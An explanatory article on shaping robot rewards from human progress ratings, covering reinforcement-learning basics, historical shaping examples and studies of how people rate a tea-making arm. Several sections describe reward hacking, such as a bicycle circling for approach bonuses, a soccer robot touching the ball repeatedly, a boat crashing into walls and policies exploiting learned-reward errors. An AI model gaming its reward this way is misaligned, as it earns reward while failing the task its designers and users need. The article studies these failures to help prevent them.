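# Reward Shaping from Human Progress Ratings and the Incentives It Creates

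## Rewards, shaping and progress ratings

A progress rating is a number from 0 to 100 that a person gives for how much of a task is complete. For example, someone watching a robot arm make a cup of tea might rate its progress from time to time, with 0 meaning the arm hasn't moved yet and 100 meaning the tea is ready. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected these ratings for a tea-making robot in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, as a way for people who are not roboticists to teach robots.

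Engineers can use the rating to train the arm through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers. They often add extra numbers along the way to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A person's estimate of progress looks like a good source of these numbers, because most people can give one and it ought to rise as the job gets done. But the program learns to do whatever brings it the extra numbers, which may not require making the tea.

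### The basic terms

The **state** is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, including where the arm is, whether the gripper holds the cup, and how much water is in it. An **action** is what the arm does in that state, and a **policy** is the rule that picks the action. After each action the arm receives a **reward**, which is a single number. An **episode** is one attempt from start to finish, and it ends in a **terminal state**, here a finished cup of tea or a smashed cup. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the term "absorbing state" for a state that the learner can never leave and that yields no further reward, such as the one where the tea is ready.

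The arm's aim is to maximise its **return**, the total reward it collects from now on, with later reward usually counted for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ is the **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the job has six sub-tasks, each taking one step, and the arm receives 1 for completing the last and 0 for everything else. If γ = 0.9 and the arm makes no mistakes, its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, at the start and 0.9², or 0.81, with three sub-tasks left.

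Those two figures are also **values**. The value of a state, written V(s), is the expected return if the arm keeps following a given policy from that state. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the arm takes action a first and then follows the policy. The **advantage** of the action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, suppose an arm with only the last sub-task left finishes it half the time and hovers the other half. The value of that state satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.91. Finishing now is worth 1, an advantage of +0.09. Hovering is worth 0.9 × 0.91, or 0.82, an advantage of −0.09. Many learning algorithms in effect make actions with positive advantage more frequent and the others rarer.

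### Why one reward at the end is slow

An untrained arm acts roughly at random. Yu and colleagues' tea task combines four kinds of movement: picking, reaching, pouring and spinning. If the arm has to choose the right movement at each of six sub-tasks, and any mistake spoils the attempt, then on average one attempt in 4⁶ = 4,096 succeeds. Every other attempt gets the same reward of 0, whether the arm dropped the cup immediately or only failed to stir. The real problem is harder, because a real arm chooses motor commands many times a second. Even after a success, it is unclear which actions earned the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles in the field.

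The remedy comes from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that to get a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement in the lever's direction. In reinforcement learning, the engineer adds a **shaping reward** F to the task's own reward R, and the learner trains on the sum:

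R′ = R + F

If the arm receives a reward of 0.1 for each sub-task it completes, it gets some reward on one attempt in four even when it acts at random. It can learn the first sub-task from that reward, then each later one in turn.

The analogy with animal training is limited because trainers change what they reward as the animal improves. In *Shaping*, lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots, and engineers commonly fix F in advance and leave it unchanged for thousands of attempts. A trainer would stop rewarding a dog that kept running in and out of the closet, but a fixed formula can't be corrected this way during training.

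### Matarić's progress estimators

Rewards for progress have a fairly long history in robotics. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) had up to four wheeled robots learn to find pucks and carry them to a home area. Each robot chose among four ready-made behaviours (wandering, dispersing, going home and resting) based on four yes-or-no conditions: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether an internal clock read night. With 16 combinations of conditions and four behaviours, the table to learn had 64 entries. The task was harder than the small table suggests because the robots had noisy sensors and kept getting in each other's way.

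Her term was "progress estimators". Matarić (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, describes them as functions that give positive or negative reinforcement "based on immediate measurable progress relative to specific goals". The one for going home operated only while a robot held a puck:

- a positive reward if the robot had moved nearer home
- a negative reward if it had moved farther away
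- 0 otherwise

A second estimator rewarded a robot for moving away from a nearby robot and punished it for failing to. Both estimators could also end a behaviour that was making no progress, so that the robot tried something else. Matarić also wanted them to reduce the effect of luck. A robot wandering with a puck may enter the home area by chance and collect the delivery reward, and then it associates wandering with delivery. A steady reward for getting closer to home reduces the influence of that chance reward.

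She compared three reward schemes in twenty fifteen-minute trials each, and scored the robots by how much they learned of a policy she had worked out by hand. With a reward only for delivering a puck, they learned at most a third of the policy. With rewards for several events, such as grasping a puck or dropping it at home, they learned about 60%. Adding the two progress estimators increased this further. The delivery-only robots used a different learning algorithm from the rest, so the gap between a third and 60% is not due only to the rewards. The comparison with and without progress estimators doesn't have this problem, because the algorithm was the same.

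The estimators worked even though they were often wrong. Radio delays made the robots' estimates of their own positions inaccurate, yet the entries that involved carrying a puck still settled quickly. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to use human ratings, which are also noisy. However, random error is a milder problem than an error the learner can find and repeat. The comparison is also limited because Matarić's signal came from position readings rather than a person's judgement.

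The homing estimator also penalised moving away from home, which turned out to matter. Even so, a robot could exploit a fixed reward for "nearer" and a fixed penalty for "farther". If the two are equal in size, it could move away in one long step, return in several short ones and gain more reward than it lost. Robots choosing among four fixed behaviours had little scope for this.

### Bicycles and soccer robots

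In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage Klassen reproduces, that it ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal, then moved away again without a penalty.

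(A different version of the story is in circulation. Parr describes a bonus for balancing, which the bicycle collects by circling because a turn towards the goal risks a fall. That could happen as well, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the reward for approach.)

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Every ordinary step costs 1, reaching the goal pays 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now nets +2 and a step back −1, so going forward and back nets +1, and the bicycle can do it again. Put the bicycle four steps from the goal, with the fourth step paying the 100, and compare the two plans at different discount factors:

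| Discount factor | Return from riding to the goal | Return from going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 |
| 1 | 106 | unlimited |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bicycle's best strategy is to ride to the goal. Raising the factor to 0.999 makes the learner more far-sighted, so it gives more weight to later rewards, and its best strategy becomes riding in a loop without ever arriving.

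More training does not help either. Harutyunyan and colleagues simplified the bicycle problem to a 20 × 20 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had learned a cycle of moves that kept earning the bonus.

Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem in Klassen's example, because a round trip then loses 2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, and traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form.

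The other standard example is a soccer robot. Its designer wants it to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball, since a robot without the ball is unlikely to score. In Parr's telling, the robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. The reward, which doesn't depend on distance or direction, is for a real step toward scoring, but one the robot can repeat any number of times.

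The tea-making arm can exploit the bonus in the same way if it receives 0.1 every time it grasps the cup, because it can put the cup down and grasp it again. If it does so every second step, with γ = 0.99, its return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5. Finishing the tea brings less than 1.6, even with all six bonuses and the final reward of 1. Smaller bonuses would fix this in principle, but Parr warns that the balance is hard to get right. For this arm, the bonus would have to be about 0.02 or less, and that limit depends on the discount factor and how quickly the arm can grasp the cup again.

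### Reward hacking

Researchers call this **reward hacking**, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. It differs from a failure to learn, such as an arm that flails about and earns nothing. The arm that keeps lifting and lowering the cup has learned very well, but from the wrong rewards.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the learner optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The tea bonuses are hackable because switching from finishing the tea to lifting the cup raises the arm's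 proxy return from under 1.6 to about 5 and lowers its true return from 0.95 (a reward of 1, five steps after the first) to 0.

The definition is harder to apply outside toy examples, because nobody has the true reward function written down. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with a boat-racing game in which the learner collected points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps. Anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong, but it is harder to write a formula that separates good racing from bad in every case. Designers who could do that would train on the formula and need no proxy. Human ratings are appealing because a person can often recognise progress on a task without being able to define it.

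Three questions decide whether it is wise to train the arm on those ratings.

- **Can a learner exploit them?** A person who sees the cup go up and down for the fifth time might hold the rating steady, or lower it, or might give credit each time the cup leaves the table. If the arm's camera view hides the cup, the person might not notice at all.
- **How do they relate to a reward function?** A rating of 80 describes how far along the job is, and there is more than one way to turn it into a payment. If the arm receives the rating itself at every step, it can sit at 80 and collect 80 indefinitely. If it receives only the change, sitting still earns nothing.
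- **How have rewards from people failed before?** The designers of the bicycle and the soccer robot wrote their bonuses as formulas, in advance. A live rater can react to what the learner does, but can also get tired, misjudge what is happening, or be fooled.

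## Collecting progress ratings from people

The usual way to collect progress ratings is to show someone a recording of the robot, pause it occasionally, and ask how much of the task is done. Small changes in how the question is asked determine what the ratings mean, and therefore what a learner can gain from them.

### How to ask

Yu and colleagues fixed the ends of the scale at 0 and 100, so raters share two reference points that each can check by looking at the scene. With **scalar feedback**, the more familiar signal, a person grades how well the robot is behaving without such reference points, so one person may give a 70 where another gives a 50.

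They also showed raters a stretch of behaviour instead of a single frame. Raters can't tell from a still image of a gripper touching a cup whether the arm is about to lift the cup or has just put it down. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe a harder case, in which a robot moves several objects one after another and the first and second picks look nearly identical, though they belong to different stages of the job.

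The recording pauses at regular intervals. Raters of the tea-making arm gave 15 ratings per run, or 20 for one longer run. If the arm drops something and recovers it between two pauses, the ratings may not reflect it.

Other teams give their raters more help. In the annotation interface for *ACAP* (2026), a robot-control system built on coding agents, people step through the video and mark when the robot first reaches each milestone on a list. If the task is to put four flowers in a vase, each flower earns 25%. The interface also hides which policy produced the run, a precaution worth copying because raters may be generous to a run they know came from the new method. A milestone list should help raters agree, but whoever writes it decides how much each step counts. In the vase task, the fourth flower earns 25% even if it is much harder to fit in than the others.

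### The same state should get the same rating

Yu and colleagues add a condition that the ratings ought to meet. For any task t and current state s,

prog_t(sᵢ, aᵢ, s) = prog_t(sⱼ, aⱼ, s) for all i and j

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two earlier states from which the robot might have reached s, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the actions that brought it there. The rating should be the same whichever way the robot arrived. If the arm lifts the cup and puts it back exactly where it was, the rating should also return to its earlier value. A rater who gives a little extra each time the cup goes up breaks this condition, and the learner can then collect that extra repeatedly.

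Real raters meet the condition only roughly, partly because human ratings are noisy. Yu and colleagues treat each rating as an approximate value, and they showed raters whole stretches of behaviour to make the ratings more reliable. These clips help raters work out the current state, but they also show how the robot got there, and a rater who has just watched the arm fumble may give a lower rating because of it. Hiding the earlier behaviour wouldn't solve this, because some of the state is invisible. Once sugar has dissolved, for example, only a rater who saw it go in knows that it is there.

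Some scoring systems deliberately break the condition. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for real robots, a run can earn 10 points across its stages and loses 0.5 for each retry. A robot can therefore finish the task with a low score or fail at the last step with a high one. Similarly, in *RoboGrade* (2026), a robot that places three rings earns 5 points, minus 0.5 for a drop and 0.5 for a retry. These scores are useful for comparing finished runs, but they are not progress ratings in Yu and colleagues' sense, because the same finished state can receive many different scores.

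### Workload and time

Yu and colleagues recruited 76 people online for two studies. The first used 40 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether progress is harder to give than scalar feedback. Half gave progress and half gave scalar feedback on the same videos of an arm reaching, pouring and spinning. Each person gave ten ratings per task and then filled in the NASA TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

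The progress group took 22 minutes 3 seconds on average and the scalar group 23 minutes 10 seconds. Neither that gap nor any difference on the questionnaire was statistically significant. With 20 people per group, the study would probably have detected a large extra burden but could have missed a modest one. The videos were also easy to judge, with a single mistake among them.

Scalar feedback may be the wrong thing to compare costs with, however. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had 12 annotators label robot recordings in several ways. Direct numerical scoring of progress took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. Marking where each sub-task ended, along with any stretches where the robot was clumsy or lost ground, took 1.5 minutes. Reviewers accepted 76% of the numerical annotations without revision and 90% of the marks. (Acceptance here means that the annotator followed the protocol,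 so it is not a measure of accuracy.)

### Five runs of the tea task

For the second online study, Yu and colleagues recruited 36 people from Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and again split them into a progress group and a scalar group. Everyone watched the same five recordings of the tea task in the same order. These are the average ratings at the last step, with the spread given as the width of the middle half of the ratings.

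| Run | Tea made? | Final progress (spread) | Final scalar feedback (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | 91.5 (2.75) | 95.1 (0.75) |
| Cup dropped onto the table instead of placed | Yes | 89.0 (15.0) | 62.7 (43.75) |
| Stirrer missed, then fetched | Yes | 94.1 (8.25) | 82.0 (23.75) |
| Stirrer missed, arm "stirs" without it | No | 61.3 (21.25) | 23.1 (50.0) |
| Cup dropped at the start | No | 23.4 (17.5) | 91.0 (10.0) |

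The three finished runs took different paths to the same result, and their final progress ratings were within about five points of each other. This is decent support for the path condition, but it comes from only one recording of each kind, and 18 raters are too few to rule out a small penalty for clumsiness.

The progress ratings also tracked the robot's progress closely over whole runs. Yu and colleagues built a reference curve that rises by 1 when the robot completes part of the task, falls by 1 when it backtracks, and stays level otherwise. The average ratings correlated with this curve at 0.97 or higher in four of the runs and at 0.895 in the run where the arm dropped the cup at the start.

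Yu and colleagues conclude that raters agree more on progress than on scalar feedback when the robot makes mistakes. The average standard deviation between raters was about 16 points for progress in all four flawed runs, and between 20 and 28 for scalar feedback. The difference was clear in the two runs with a dropped cup but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in the two with a missed stirrer (p = 0.060 and 0.058).

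A standard deviation of 16 is still large when the reward is the change from one rating to the next. In a perfect run, progress rises by about 6 points between pauses. If a different person supplied each rating, the noise in the change would be about 23 points (16 × √2), nearly four times the signal. It is sensible to have one person rate the whole run, because part of the disagreement comes from some people being consistently generous and others strict, and that part then cancels out.

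### What a learner would do with these scores

Dropping the cup onto the table instead of placing it lowers the arm's final progress rating by 2.5 points, a difference too small to tell from noise with this many raters. Suppose the arm receives its average final rating as a single reward at the end, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If dropping the cup is three steps quicker than placing it, dropping it gives the higher discounted reward. With scalar feedback, dropping the cup would have to save 42 steps to do so. A learner trained on progress alone therefore has almost no incentive to be gentle, and spills, breakages and rough handling have to be penalised separately.

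Scalar feedback has the opposite weakness. The run in which the arm dropped the cup at the start and never made any tea ended with a grade of 91.0, not significantly below the perfect run's. Training on only the final scalar grade would favor this run over one that finished the tea with one corrected mistake, which earned 82.0. Scalar raters grade the robot's recent behavior, and by the last step the drop was long past. The problem would be smaller if the learner received every grade along the way, because the low ones just after the drop would count against the run.

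The scalar raters also agreed with each other on that last grade more closely than the progress raters did on theirs, so close agreement between raters is weak evidence that a rating measures what the designer wants.

The two columns have errors in different places, which suggests using both. Taking the lower of the two final scores gives 91.5 for the perfect run, 82.0 for the corrected one, 62.7 for the cup dropped onto the table, and about 23 for each of the two failures. Every finished run ranks above every unfinished one, and the clumsy runs rank below the clean one. However, this is only arithmetic on five pairs of averages. Nobody has trained a robot on the combined score, which would require collecting two ratings at every pause.

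### Passers-by rate their own attempts

The third study was closer to ordinary use. Yu and colleagues set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 people who walked past, turning away anyone familiar with robots. Each person practised with a game controller for up to three minutes, then tried once to pick up a jar of topping and pour it onto an ice cream. The arm replayed the attempt and stopped ten times, and at each stop the person gave a progress rating and a scalar grade, in random order. An experimenter explained both signals again each time.

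Of the 40 attempts, 34 succeeded, though few were direct. Fourteen people shook the jar a little to test the grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check their aim. One person failed to pour, returned the arm to its starting position and began again, and their progress ratings show the reset. A signal that punished every such detour would discourage sensible checking, so there is some merit in a progress measure that tolerates indirect paths.

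Thirty-four of the participants gave ratings. Yu and colleagues excluded two who had answered 100 to everything, leaving 32. That is reasonable in a study, but someone training a robot live has to spot such a rater before the learner acts on the ratings. If the reward is the rating itself, a learner rated by someone who always answers 100 gets the maximum reward even when it does nothing.

To separate finished runs from failures, Yu and colleagues used a cut-off of 90, roughly the average final progress of the finished runs online. Every failed attempt in the lobby ended below 90, while the successful ones averaged 98.8. There are several reasons not to rely on this number:

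- There were at most six failures to catch. A cut-off that missed 40% of failures would still catch six out of six about one time in twenty.
- The raters had driven the arm themselves and knew how the attempt had ended. A stranger watching a video might not.
- Online, the finished run with the dropped cup averaged 89.0, so the same cut-off would have marked it as a failure.

Progress ratings again varied less, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 against 25.5. But each person here rated a different attempt. Most attempts succeeded, and progress in a successful attempt has to rise from near 0 to near 100, so some of the similarity comes from the question itself.

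Even a reliable cut-off would show only that people can tell finished runs from unfinished ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that selecting among runs requires only that the scores rank them correctly, whereas shaping exposes the scores to a policy that optimises against them.

### Reward sketching

DeepMind researchers had already trained robots on human judgements of progress. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to scrub through a video of the robot and draw a curve underneath it, showing progress on a scale from 0 to 1. A green band at the top of the scale was reserved for frames in which the robot had achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way, far more than by stopping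 to type numbers. The annotators were experts, unlike Yu and colleagues' raters.

Annotators agreed well about which moments in a video were better than others, but often disagreed about the overall scale of the curve. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained a model on comparisons within a single video rather than training it to reproduce the sketched values. If the sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. To keep the goal distinct, a second rule required frames sketched above 0.85 to score at least 0.9, and frames below that to score no more than 0.7. Together, the two rules keep the order of the frames and the distinction between finished and unfinished, but discard most of the rest of the scale.

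The annotators sketched 894 videos for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The model then scored a far larger store of old recordings, and Cabi and colleagues trained policies on those scores without running the robot during training. They tested block lifting and stacking from ten starting positions in each condition:

| Task | Familiar blocks | Harder shapes and positions | Unseen objects |
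|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stacking | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts. In a separate experiment, the policy and the reward model learned together, starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, while a person added about 65 more sketches. Within eight hours, the robot learned to insert a USB key more than 80% of the time.

These numbers describe the final policies. Cabi and colleagues report that policies in early rounds often exploited "delusions", where the reward model gave high scores to unwanted behaviour. To fix this, they sketched some of those episodes, retrained the model and trained a new policy, usually two or three times per task. The errors were in the model's predictions, not in the sketches, and removing them required a person to look at what the robot actually did.

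Cabi and colleagues also name tasks that would be hard to sketch, such as those where speed matters or the motion is cyclic, like walking. Later results fit this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared people's completion ratings with benchmark scores and found that they agreed best on simple tasks that are easy to judge by eye, and less well where the score depended on things like velocity. The raters weren't always at fault, since one humanoid benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that people did not accept as walking or crawling.

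### Policies trained on judgements of progress

Yu and colleagues compared their ratings with a reward function learned from the demonstrations and suggested that progress could expose reward hacking, but they left training a policy on the ratings to future work. Most researchers who have trained policies on human judgements of progress did not ask people for a percentage.

The largest example is an earlier paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022). People watched an agent follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house and marked the moments when it moved towards the goal or away from it. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 for each five-minute episode, and trained a reward model on them. An agent trained with both imitation of people and the model's rewards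 succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which was 93% of the human rate and significantly better than imitation alone.

A mark needs no scale, so it no longer matters that some raters are generous and others strict. But people tend to judge what is in front of them, and the Interactive Agents Team warn that this could produce a myopic agent, one that avoids any step people often mark as a setback, even when that step is the only way to the goal. For example, a robot arm that has filled the cup with cold water has to empty it before it can make tea, and a hasty rater might mark the emptying as lost progress.

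Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid percentages because the size of a setback can be hard to judge. When a cup slips out of the gripper and falls back onto the table, the robot has clearly lost progress, but it is hard to say how much. Their annotators marked stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and a language model did the same independently. The two agreed on the main category for 88% of 8,146 recordings. The numerical scale came from elapsed time in successful runs, and the marks corrected its direction wherever a run went wrong. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies trained with rewards from the resulting model succeeded in 60% of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with about 23% for the task reward alone.

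Cao and colleagues made similar use of their marks, which take less effort to collect. When inserting a star-shaped piece, a task for which their reward model had seen no labels, the resulting policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 10 with the best rival model. That difference could be due to chance. When moving tubes into a rack, the policy succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 5.

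*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) comes closest to collecting numerical progress ratings. People gave partial credit, on a six-point scale from 0 to 1, to robot runs and to videos of humans doing the tasks. For simulated runs, the simulator assigned the credit automatically from task milestones. The researchers then trained reward models and ran reinforcement learning. The credit covers the whole run, so it doesn't show when the robot gained or lost ground. Ratings from untrained people at regular pauses, which Yu and colleagues proposed, would show this, but none of these projects trained a policy on them.

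## What a progress rating measures

Suppose someone rates the tea-making arm's progress at 80. The rating could be a reward for the arm's present state, or a value, an estimate of how well things will go from here. If the previous rating was 70, the rise of 10 could be an advantage, a sign that the last action was better than the arm's usual behaviour. Each interpretation calls for a different learning rule, and an arm trained with the wrong one may never finish making the tea.

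Researchers who build automatic progress models use the number in several ways. *ROVER* (2025), a system in which vision-language models reason about robot videos, defines its value function as task progress from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that designers variously interpret a single score per state as progress, the chance of success, a value or similarity to the goal. *AgentPRM* (2025), a method for scoring the steps of language-model agents, calls the value of a state its "promise" and reserves "progress" for the advantage. For example, an agent assigned to comment on a web page may have to leave the page to log in. Logging in still has a positive advantage because the agent can't post without it.

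### When reward comes only at completion

Suppose the arm receives 1 when the tea is ready and 0 at every other step. If T is the number of steps left until then, the value of a state is

V(s) = E[γᵀ⁻¹]

where E means the average over possible futures, and futures in which the arm never finishes count as 0. With γ = 1, the value is simply the chance of finishing. The reward is 0 throughout the stretch in which a rater gives numbers such as 20 or 80, so those numbers can't be measuring it. They behave like a value, because they rise as completion gets closer and fall when the arm loses something it needs.

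A rise in the rating then behaves like an advantage. For an action that takes the arm from s to s′ with certainty,

A(s, a) = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward R is 0 before the last step, so with γ = 1 the advantage is V(s′) − V(s). If the rating is 100 times the value, the change in rating from s to s′ is 100 times the advantage.

The match is only approximate in practice, because a value depends on the policy. The table compares a steady progress rating with the values for two arms, one that makes no mistakes and one that gets each sub-task right half the time and fails the whole attempt if it makes any mistake.

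| Sub-tasks done (of 6) | Progress rating | Value, faultless arm (γ = 0.9) | Value, error-prone arm (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All three columns put the states in the same order, but with different gaps between them. The first and fifth sub-tasks each add 17 points to the rating, but the first raises the error-prone arm's chance of success by less than 0.02, while the fifth raises it by 0.25.

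The difference is bigger for the faultless arm. Its second correct step raises the value from 0.656 to 0.729, but the advantage is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, because this arm always takes a correct step. Hovering at the same point has an advantage of −0.07. A rise in the rating measures how much of the task the arm has just done, whereas an advantage compares that progress with what the policy usually achieves.

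*PF-RL* (2026), a method for training robots that follow written instructions, computes advantages from a learned value. Its developers labelled stretches of real robot behaviour by hand as progress, stagnation or regression, with ten of each for four tasks. The median advantage was highest for progress and lowest for regression in every task. But some stretches of progress scored near or below zero, because the advantage measures progress relative to the pace the model has learned to predict.

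One solution is to choose the policy deliberately. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that scores each step of a language model's reasoning by how much that step raises a separate "prover" policy's chance of success. The prover takes the best of four attempts by a reference model. A human rater has no such policy written down, and two raters who imagine the rest of the task differently can reasonably give different ratings.

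### Which learning rule fits

| If the number is | The learner should |
|---|---|
| a reward | add up the numbers over time, with discounting, and maximise the total |
| a value | choose actions that lead to higher-rated states, without adding up the ratings |
| an advantage | make actions with high numbers more frequent, without adding up later numbers |

The most serious mistake with progress ratings is to treat a value as a reward. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on long visual tasks, proves that this can favor a learner that never finishes. Suppose the last part of the task accounts for a share α of all progress, with α below one half. One learner quickly completes everything except that part and then stops making progress, while another advances steadily and finishes the task at step T. If each receives its progress level as a reward at every step, the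 first learner earns more whenever T is greater than 1/(1 − 2α).

For the tea task α is 1/6, so this happens in any attempt of two steps or more. Over 20 steps, the arm that holds at 5/6 collects 16.7 and the arm that finishes at step 20 collects 10.5. A fast arm that finished in six steps and went on collecting 1 per step would collect 17.5. But episodes often end when the tea is ready, and in that case the fast arm collects only 3.5.

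Treating a reward as an advantage causes the opposite problem. The arm gets 0 for each of the first five sub-tasks, so a myopic learner, which uses only the number it has just received, has no incentive to do any of them.

### The correlation of 0.83

Yu and colleagues suggested that a progress function might represent a reward function. They learned a reward from the demonstrations in the ice-cream study and compared it with the participants' ratings. The learned reward had an average correlation of 0.83 with progress ratings and 0.19 with scalar feedback, a highly significant difference.

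They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the adversarial version, a learner imitates the demonstrations while a classifier tries to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrator's. The classifier gives each step a score f and estimates the probability that it came from a demonstration as

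D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy picks that action. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), so it earns more for steps that look like the demonstrator's. The two take turns improving.

Fu and colleagues split the score into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They prove that if each action's outcome is certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and training succeeds fully, then g is the true reward plus a constant, h is the value plus a constant, and f is the advantage. The method therefore produces a candidate for each thing a progress rating might measure, but Yu and colleagues don't specify which function they correlated with the ratings. The proof also assumes optimal demonstrations, but the ones used here came from beginners, and some ended in failure.

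A larger problem is that almost any two quantities that rise during a demonstration will correlate. If a participant's ten ratings climb evenly from 10 to 100, they correlate with some simple signals as follows:

| Signal over the ten pauses | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 |
| Value with γ = 0.9, ending at 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 for the first five pauses, 1 for the last five | 0.87 |
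| Reward of 1 at completion, 0 before | 0.52 |

A switch that flips halfway through the run and a value function both score above 0.83. The actual reward for finishing the task scores lowest. A common test of progress models checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher. Liang and colleagues make a similar objection to this test, which is that any score that rises with time passes it.

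The low figure for scalar feedback, 0.19, has a similar explanation. Scalar grades stay high throughout a clean run, and a nearly flat series doesn't correlate much with a rising one. An advantage would also be nearly flat in a competent run, so the low correlation doesn't mean scalar feedback is a worse guide to which actions the arm should take.

Yu and colleagues also calculated the correlation on the same demonstrations they used to learn the reward. A stronger test would use new demonstrations, remove the effect of elapsed time, and concentrate on setbacks. When one participant restarted the task, for example, the progress ratings dropped, whereas a learned reward that tracked only elapsed time would have kept rising. Without such a test, the correlation is weak evidence that progress is a reward, and it is at least as consistent with progress being a value.

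### Feedback that depends on the learner

A reward function assigns the same reward to the same action in the same state, however good the learner is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback works this way.

In one experiment, researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two attempts, the "bad" dog crossed the green squares, the "alright" dog took a safe detour and the "good" dog took the best route.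 In the third attempt, every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before, and to punish it otherwise. Feedback for the "bad" group differed significantly from feedback for the other two. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage. The advantage is about 0 for a dog that repeats its usual detour and negative for a good dog that slips into the detour. Yet the "alright" dogs got the harshest feedback on average, though not significantly harsher than the "good" dogs did.

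MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an algorithm for such feedback called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the person's feedback, α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to f. If f is the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

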